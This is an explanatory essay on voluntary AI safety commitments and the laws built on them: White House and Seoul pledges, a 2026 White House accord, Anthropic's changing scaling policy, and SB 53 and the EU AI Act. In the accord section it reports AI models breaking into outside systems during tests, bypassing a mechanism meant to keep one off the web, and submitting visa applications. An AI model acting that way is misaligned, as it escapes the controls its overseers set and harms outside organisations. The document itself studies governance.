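The definition probably spread further than the principles because countries benefit from using the same one. A legislature gives up little by doing so, and companies that sell in several countries can more easily work out which laws apply to them. Following the principles, however, requires governments to spend money or restrict somebody. A definition only settles what a law covers, so its spread is not evidence that anyone has made AI systems safer or fairer.

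### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. These companies promised to take specific actions themselves, unlike the signatories at Asilomar.

The first commitment was to red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find out whether it will do something dangerous. The White House's July text, *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), required companies to draw on independent experts for all major releases within its scope. Companies also agreed to share information about risks, reward outsiders who report flaws, and protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards.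 Companies agreed to mark AI-made images and audio as well. The September text, *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), exempted material that is obviously artificial, such as an assistant's default voice.

According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the July text applied only to models more powerful than any then released, while the September version applied to any model more powerful than the company's own best one. A company well behind the leaders could therefore have signed the July text without having to do anything for its next model.

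The commitments had no enforcer. Fortune (2023) noted on the day of the announcement that they did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. According to the National Law Review, industry leaders said the commitments matched what the first seven companies were already doing. If so, those companies could comply without changing anything, like the drivers in Abbott and colleagues' example who already drove below the speed limit.

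Part of the voluntary commitments became binding in October 2023, when President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety-test results. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, as PPC Land recounts. The voluntary commitments stayed in place because they did not depend on the order, and companies had promised to keep them until regulation covered the same issues.

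### What the companies could show

Wang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024, using only documents the companies had published themselves. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments' wording. Two researchers independently scored each company on every indicator and agreed on about 76 per cent of the scores. The whole team discussed the rest.

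The average company met 53 per cent of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest at 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic at 80 and Google at 77, and Apple scored lowest at 13. The averages for the eight commitments varied widely:

| Commitment | One thing that earned a point | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marking AI-made content | A tool to check whether the company's system made an image | 92% |
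| Public reporting | Describing a model's limitations | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | Taking steps to protect children | 55% |
| Sharing information | Giving the government non-public information about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming | Testing by outside experts | 35% |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | Supporting AI education for students and workers | 35% |
| Rewarding reports of flaws | Including AI systems in an existing reward scheme | 34% |
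| Protecting model weights | A programme to detect threats from insiders | 17% |

The paper gives two figures for model weights. The abstract and introduction report 17 per cent, and the introduction lists Palantir among 11 companies with no points. The results section and score tables report 23 per cent because the tables give Palantir full marks. The text also states that no company received full marks, which fits the lower figure. The overall average rounds to 53 per cent with either figure.

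A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so the study measures visible compliance. A company that guarded its weights well without disclosing how would score the same as one that left them unprotected. Companies have good reason to keep some security measures secret, and only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required them to publish anything. The low score for model weights is therefore weak evidence that companies protect them badly. The low score for rewarding reports of flaws is more worrying, since a reward scheme works only if outsiders know about it.

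Some scores are probably too generous. Most companies got full scores for marking AI-made content, but eight of the 16 had nothing to mark because they did not make models that produce audio or images. The other eight still averaged 84 per cent. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Wang and colleagues gave credit for useful steps even when a company's other actions contradicted them, because the White House had never defined what would be enough.

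The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 per cent, and the other ten companies averaged 41 per cent. Early signatories had two more months to publish evidence, but both groups had more than fifteen months, so the extra time can't explain much of the difference. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already fitted the first group's business better. The forum may also have helped its members, since it publishes guidance on meeting such commitments, but companies that care about safety are more likely to join.

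These figures do not show how companies would have behaved without the commitments. Every company described its models' capabilities, for instance, but sellers have commercial reasons to do that anyway. The only clear cases of companies sharing non-public information with the government were agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, examine models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute did not exist when those companies made the commitments, so the agreements might have resulted from the promise to share information or from the institute's creation.

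Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments define what counts as fulfilment, vary with a company's role and require regular public reports. They recommend varying commitments by role partly because several signatories had promised to protect model weights but mostly did not develop models. Separate White House commitments on sexual images had already taken this approach in 2024, with different obligations for Meta and Microsoft.

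### The Seoul commitments and their deadline

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and Britain, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine had already made the White House commitments. The others included companies that the US government could not easily have persuaded to sign, such as Samsung, France's Mistral, China's Zhipu and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. Four more companies joined later.

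The companies agreed to assess the risks of their most advanced models before and during training and when deploying them, as ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development* describes. They also agreed to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and to explain how they would keep models below them. They promised not to develop or deploy any model they could not keep below the thresholds. Each company had to publish a safety framework covering these points before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

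About a dozen of the 20 companies had published a framework by the end of the Paris summit, counting a draft from xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs before the Seoul meeting, so the pledge can't have prompted those. But Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs in the ten days before the summit ended. This clustering near the deadline is fairly good evidence that the pledge changed what some companies did. It does not show that their models became safer, because a company could meet the deadline with a framework that set its thresholds very high.

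The Seoul pledge had less effect after its deadline. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, still counted only 12 companies with safety frameworks in December 2025. Most of the signatories missing from its list were based outside the United States. The hosts of the Paris summit had shifted its focus to investment and the wider use of AI, and no official body was responsible for following up with late companies. Laws in California and the EU now require large developers to write safety frameworks, so a framework that first appeared in 2026 is weaker evidence that the pledge worked.

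### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" here is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, not a term for machines cleverer than people (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord, but Amazon and Microsoft, which had made both earlier sets of commitments, did not.

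The accord followed several incidents in which AI models broke into outside computer systems during tests. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed models that reached beyond their test environments.

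The signatories agreed that companies training and deploying the most advanced models should have four layers of controls and auditing:

- Internal controls track what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They should cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and stop models from entering systems they were not meant to reach.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
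- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls too.
- A committee of independent board members receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies will also meet regularly to agree on standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal requirement and specifies no penalty or anyone to impose one. It mentions that turning the measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense.

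#### The case for it

The accord is more specific than the 2023 commitments about who should check a company's work and who should receive the findings. Executives may find an auditor's report to independent directors harder to ignore than an internal memo. The need for such reporting was apparent on the day of signing. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

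Supporters also argue that safety is good business. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the White House meeting that safety is how companies earn trust. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described the accord as a start. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Congress was at an impasse over AI legislation, which Trump opposes. The realistic alternative for now may therefore have been no federal rule at all, which is the comparison Thierer recommends for judging soft law.

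#### The case against it

Critics doubt that companies will voluntarily accept large costs. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce the risks, because the public bears the harm from unsafe decisions. The free-riding problem recurs here, and it is worse because much of the damage from an accident falls on outsiders.

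Companies do bear some of that damage. OpenAI faces a class action over a breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and Anthropic warned investors that it might face large and unpredictable legal claims. But it's unclear which laws apply when a model acts on its own, so lawsuits are an uncertain incentive.

The accord may also contain little that is new. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the six companies had already adopted several of the accord's practices, which had not always worked. The model behind the Hugging Face breach had bypassed an internal mechanism meant to keep it off the web. An outside auditor might have noticed the weakness, but the company's own staff might have too, and the accord does not require a company to delay a release after a bad report.

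The Federal Trade Commission could perhaps pursue a signatory for deceiving the public about its promises. Duball points out that Trump left the commission off his list of agencies that would deal with harmful uses of AI. The omission did not change the commission's powers, but it does not suggest that the administration plans to use them against signatories.

#### What has happened since

A White House task force has taken up the accord. Its first "action" followed an incident in which a model Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). On 15 October the task force adopted its charter and commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers. It has 120 days to answer questions about how the government should handle AI (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets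 to work*). If that period began on the day the charter was adopted, it ends in mid-February 2027.

The accord set no dates, but on 3 December the task force and the six signatories agreed on deadlines. (The White House listed SpaceX, xAI's parent company, in place of xAI.) By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls, and by 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

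The promise about boards is weaker. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance. Semafor's report, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), said the meeting "adds heft" to the accord. The meeting makes the accord easier to check, since anyone will be able to ask in January which companies have named an auditor. But Stan notes that auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and none of the announced deadlines is for publishing the findings.

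None of the deadlines had passed by early December. The Seoul experience suggests that most signatories will meet the deadlines for visible, fairly cheap steps, such as hiring an auditor, which costs a large AI company far less than holding back a model while competitors release theirs.

### How the five texts compare with those that lasted

This table uses the same seven features as before, counting only the first five years of each text, or the time since its adoption if that is shorter.

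| Feature | Asilomar AI Principles (2017) | OECD AI Principles (2019) | White House commitments (2023) | Seoul commitments (2024) | White House accord (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General wording | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Standing body | No | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Planned revision | No | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Gatekeeper | No | No | No | No | No |
| Outside verification | No | No | Partly | No | Partly |
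| Route into law | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| Private benefit | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |

Some of these entries are debatable. The White House commitments get "partly" for planned revision because they were meant to expire once regulation replaced them, and "partly" for a route into law because of the Biden order. The accord's standing body is partial because the companies have promised to keep meeting, but the task force may not last. Its outside verification is partial because each company chooses and pays its own auditor, although these auditors, unlike Responsible Care's, are supposed to assess whether the controls work.

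None of the five newer frameworks has a gatekeeper. Among the ten older ones, gatekeepers and private benefit best distinguished those that lasted from those that faded. By that standard, the Asilomar principles should fade, and so far they mostly have, though people still quote them. The OECD's definition of AI should last because legislators benefit from using the same one. The future of the OECD's AI principles is harder to predict because, unlike its privacy guidelines, they give governments no trade-related reason to follow them.

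Federal agencies or insurers could still become gatekeepers for the accord. Agencies could refuse to buy models from a company without a satisfactory audit, or insurers could refuse to cover that company. Either step would attach consequences to a bad audit report, which the accord does not do, and would not require an act of Congress.

The Seoul commitments had the least institutional support, with no standing body and nobody to penalise companies that were late. But the signatories agreed to produce a document that legislators could later require, which gave the commitments a route into law. Their influence now depends more on what the laws require of those documents than on whether the signatories remember the pledge.

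## AI companies' own safety frameworks and the laws built on them

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. Companies later promised at Seoul to publish frameworks of this kind. California, New York and the EU have since put much of the idea into law, while Anthropic has withdrawn the most demanding promise in its own framework.

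### How a framework works

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy began with capability thresholds, which describe dangerous things a future model might be able to do, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon. Anthropic would test its models for signs of these abilities. A model that crossed a threshold needed stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of its weights. If Anthropic couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, it would pause development and deployment, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts.

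Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. ASL-2 covered the models of 2023, and ASL-3 was for models that could help people make weapons. Anthropic left the higher levels largely undefined because it did not yet know what they would need to include.

Anthropic had to test often enough that no model could become dangerous between two tests. It measured progress in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the methods. It would test again whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, and it wanted tests that would give a warning at a sixth of the dangerous level. If a model with effective compute *E* passed, the danger should begin above 6*E*, so the next test, at 4*E*, would come before any model reached it.

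Anthropic's public log of changes to the policy includes its review of the first year (Anthropic, 2026). The company had finished one round of tests three days late and had not designed the tests in one subject to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that neither lapse had added much risk. It deserves credit for reporting these lapses, but in October 2024 it relaxed both rules it had missed, extending the three-month testing interval to six months and replacing the sixfold margin with a more general requirement.

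Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4. Eight days earlier, it had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protecting model weights against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that theft by the few employees capable of it would not change the risk much.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development too. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds "critical capability levels" and also covers harmful manipulation. All three companies choose their own thresholds and decide for themselves whether a model has crossed one.

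### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced the earlier text entirely. Anthropic had previously committed itself to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. It dropped that commitment and split the policy into plans it expects to carry out alone and recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. This table summarises both:

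| What a model could do | What Anthropic plans to do in any case | What Anthropic thinks every leading developer should show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep its ASL-3 protections or improve them | That individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing it |
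| Help expert teams make new weapons far deadlier than COVID-19 | Apply protections at least as strong to more of the likely routes, and advise policymakers | The same for well-funded attackers, which would probably require much stronger security |
| Sabotage important work, such as the training of later models | Report on the model's abilities, its monitoring and the risk | That the model won't sabotage work in a way that makes a global catastrophe substantially more likely |
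| Automate AI research or greatly speed it up | Start ambitious security research, log all critical development work and publish reports that outsiders review | That the developer can resist the most capable governments and its own staff, including its chief executive |

Anthropic kept two conditional promises to delay models that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that case, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good. Neither promise applies when several companies are closely matched and one of them is careless. Anthropic changed the policy because it might face that situation, in which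 a pause would set it back the most.

The new version also requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals against which Anthropic grades itself. The goals are not "hard commitments", but Anthropic promises to try not to lower one merely because it can't meet it. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, describing the dangers of its models, the safeguards, and why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. If they rely heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose similar risks anyway, the report also needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the directors.

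A Risk Report must have outside review only if it covers a model capable of transforming research in the way described above and its public version leaves out so much that a reader couldn't judge its conclusions. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. They receive a nearly complete copy and have 30 days to publish their comments, but they can't stop a release. About once a year, another outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether the results were safe. Anthropic accepted more outside checking than before, but it also removed the promise that outsiders had the most reason to check.

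### Did Anthropic break its word?

Anthropic (2026) explained the change in a post the same day, saying it had found the thresholds much more ambiguous than it expected. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing was not enough to show that the risk was high. The company had supported a longer laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

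Anthropic also cited slow government action and the difficulty of the higher safety levels. The research organisation RAND had judged that the strongest security standard for model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought that would defeat the policy's purpose.

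Critics accused Anthropic of breaking its word. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (October 2024) still described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Employees and legislators could reasonably have relied on that commitment. A promise to stop also matters most when stopping would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew this one because it expected to face that situation.

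The opposing view is that revision is healthy, because a promise that a company knows it will not keep falsely reassures the public. Anthropic had always called the policy a living document, announced the change openly, and still publishes the old versions. NIH also loosened its DNA rules, but it did so after experiments had eased safety concerns, and the laboratories did not make the decision. Anthropic changed its own rules while expecting the danger to grow, because competitors and governments had not joined in.

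The accusation seems to describe fairly what happened to the promise, but seems weaker as a charge of bad faith. The promise had also been less absolute than its summary suggested. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe. From October 2024 it could consider lowering its safeguards if another leading developer crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk to the world.

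Anthropic's reasons fit the pattern in older voluntary schemes, whose members dropped burdensome commitments when competitors did not match them or legislation became less likely. But according to Anthropic, before 2026 the need to meet the policy's ASL-3 standard led it to build better filters for dangerous content, and some other companies have since built similar ones. Outsiders cannot easily check what Anthropic would have built without the policy.

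### Later versions and a voluntary delay

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, from July, as current on 2 December.

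The May change shows how much can depend on a definition. Under version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help" a moderately resourced team with expert support. In version 3.4, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets the threshold at a model that can replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists. The new threshold looks harder to reach, although Anthropic said it made the change to track the real danger better. The new wording is at least more specific, which should make it easier for outsiders to dispute Anthropic's conclusion.

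Anthropic has met some of its new goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company built an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters, almost three months before the 1 January 2027 deadline. The company judged the result itself by comparing the system's findings with those of outsiders it had offered rewards.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced a delay that the policy did not require. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had put off training its next generation of models by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and might wait longer if it was not satisfied in January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the same announcement as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic's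 shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened. The rise is poor evidence that investors welcomed the caution, because rumours of a breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated that weekend.

The delay shows that a company can stop without having promised to, and that it will do much less alone than it wants everyone to do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to build the next one. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges that Anthropic only sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts the company.

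### Permission to match a careless competitor

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause saying it may adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must then acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. In a looser clause from February 2025, Google DeepMind warned that its use of its framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

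The argument for such clauses is that one company's safeguards achieve little if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. It is strongest for misuse, because someone who wants to build a weapon can choose the unguarded model. It is weaker for a model that escapes its developer's control, because a second uncontrolled model adds danger regardless of what the first one does.

If every leading company has such a clause, the least careful one can influence the safeguards of all the others. Each company could also excuse its own free riding by pointing to a competitor's. OpenAI's duty to announce an adjustment reduces this problem, because outsiders could at least dispute its judgement. Anthropic's policy also includes a clause meant to raise standards. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant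 effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

### What an outside index found

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2017 Asilomar AI meeting, publishes an AI Safety Index. Its staff collect companies' published documents and survey answers, and a panel of outside experts uses these to grade each company in several areas, including risk assessment and safety frameworks. The December 2025 index covered eight companies, and the best overall grade was a C+, for Anthropic and OpenAI.

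The July 2026 edition covered nine companies and found that four had weakened earlier commitments. That is a high proportion, given that most of the commitments were less than three years old. The figure depends on what counts as weakening, since a company can remove one promise and add several reporting duties in the same revision, as Anthropic did.

The institute also campaigns for binding rules, so evidence that voluntary promises fail helps its case. The grades depend on the panel's judgement and favour companies that publish more. The finding about weakened commitments is easier to check than the grades, because anyone can compare a company's old and new policies if both are public.

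### From company policy to law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, tests for them, applies safeguards, protects model weights and uses outside evaluators. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while allowing public bodies to check their claims. The law also aims to give legislators evidence for future rules. (One contributor to that study has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.)

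New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely, and Ziosi notes that Illinois has adopted a similar approach. In the EU, the AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic" risks from the most powerful general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
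| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main companies covered | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train | Broadly the same | Providers of models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| Duty on frameworks | Publish one and follow it | Publish one and follow it | Signatories write one, follow it and give it to the EU's AI Office |
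| Reporting serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Power to keep a model off the market | No | No | Yes |
| Position in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |

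For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the largest European fine would be $600 million, while the largest California fine for a single violation would be $1 million. A short delay to an important model could easily cost such a company more than the California maximum.

The American laws adopted the framework's thresholds, tests and safeguards but left out the duty to stop. New York's legislature had passed a ban on releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed it and cut the penalties. The EU code is closer to Anthropic's original policy because a company that signs it defines the risks it will accept and promises to proceed with a model only if it stays within them. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both must still meet the AI Act's requirements.

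Anthropic and GovAI both credit the voluntary frameworks with helping to shape these laws. Anthropic has an interest in that account, but the laws resemble the frameworks closely enough to make it credible. If so, parts of the frameworks have already become binding law, much faster than most of the older soft law did.

#### The threat of federal pre-emption

Congress could still override, or pre-empt, the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and Congress had passed no general pre-emption law by early December 2026.

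Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Mowshowitz would accept pre-emption only for the specific matters a federal law already covers. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, only EU law would require American developers to keep a framework, and only for models they offer there.

### Can a company still weaken a policy that the law makes it follow?

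SB 53 makes it riskier for a company to secretly break the promises in its safety framework, but the company can still weaken or withdraw them openly. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Until then, it must follow the framework it has, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. Less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause.

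The law may not apply to a company's best-known policy. Anthropic handles legal requirements in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, and version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy leaves California's definition of catastrophic risk to such documents. A company can therefore keep a modest framework for the regulator and a more ambitious one for the public. Separate documents are sensible because legal definitions may not suit the company's own risk assessment, but a company that breaks an ambitious public promise may not have violated the framework the law requires.

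Legal enforcement could weaken companies' promises. Before SB 53, a company that missed a precise target risked embarrassment. Now, missing a target in a framework covered by the law could lead to a fine, so the company's lawyers have reason to prefer vaguer language. California's attorney general would struggle to prove that a company had failed to take "appropriate" measures.

The best protection against this is a legal minimum for what the framework must contain. The EU comes closer to having one, because a signatory that scrapped its limits on acceptable risk would no longer meet the code, and the AI Office can demand information and test models itself. But companies still propose their own limits, and the Commission has been able to impose fines for only four months, so it is too early to tell whether it would reject a limit as too lax.

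### A standards body run by the companies

No one with authority over all the leading developers decides which tests are adequate or which auditors are competent. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) observes that there are no shared standards for how the findings of safety assessments should change the way companies release their models. This gap is more pressing because the White House accord requires its signatories to hire outside auditors by the end of December.

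The heads of the leading companies agree that someone should set rules for the most powerful models but disagree about who. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wants a federal agency that can block a release, like the one that regulates aviation. Sam Altman of OpenAI prefers an American-led international forum that certifies companies and countries. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed in July 2026 a body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms under government supervision. Companies would fund it, and Fortune (2026) reports that its board would include independent experts and people from the open-source community.

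The Trump administration considered a similar plan. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for a regulator that would answer to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The proposal came partly from dissatisfaction with improvised government decisions. Lawfare recounts that the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable a model called Fable 5, and that the White House put similar pressure on OpenAI. The government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. It had controlled access to the models without a published standard that companies could follow in advance.

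The plan then stalled. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had reportedly advised Trump against it (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). In September, The Information reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 (*Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*). Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and its enforcement powers were still undefined (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

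The fullest list of its planned tasks is in a Chinese-language summary of that report by 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The body would:

- support testing by outsiders before a model's release;
- set rules for reporting safety and security incidents;
- spell out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises;
- certify auditors.

Spelling out the earlier promises would fill a gap that Wang and colleagues found in the 2023 White House commitments. The working group had not decided whether the body should also run its own tests, which might duplicate those of the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The first round of assessments would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models.

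Competitors have reason to be suspicious, because an expensive testing requirement would be easier for Google to meet than for a start-up. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes the head of Cohere, a smaller Canadian AI company, who accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Funding is another problem. Hassabis expects most of the money to come from industry, because testing needs costly experts and computing power. CFR would let industry pay for shared testing facilities but would allow only neutral funding for the work of defining "safe" and "tested". That division is sensible, because a body that depended on three companies for its budget would find it hard to write a standard that one of them failed.

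The new body would provide a permanent organisation and better outside verification, but older schemes suggest that these achieve little unless somebody acts on bad results. FINRA can act because American law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to belong to it, and it can fine them or expel them from the business. An AI company that disliked the new body's rules could leave, unless a government, an insurer or a large customer required its certificate.
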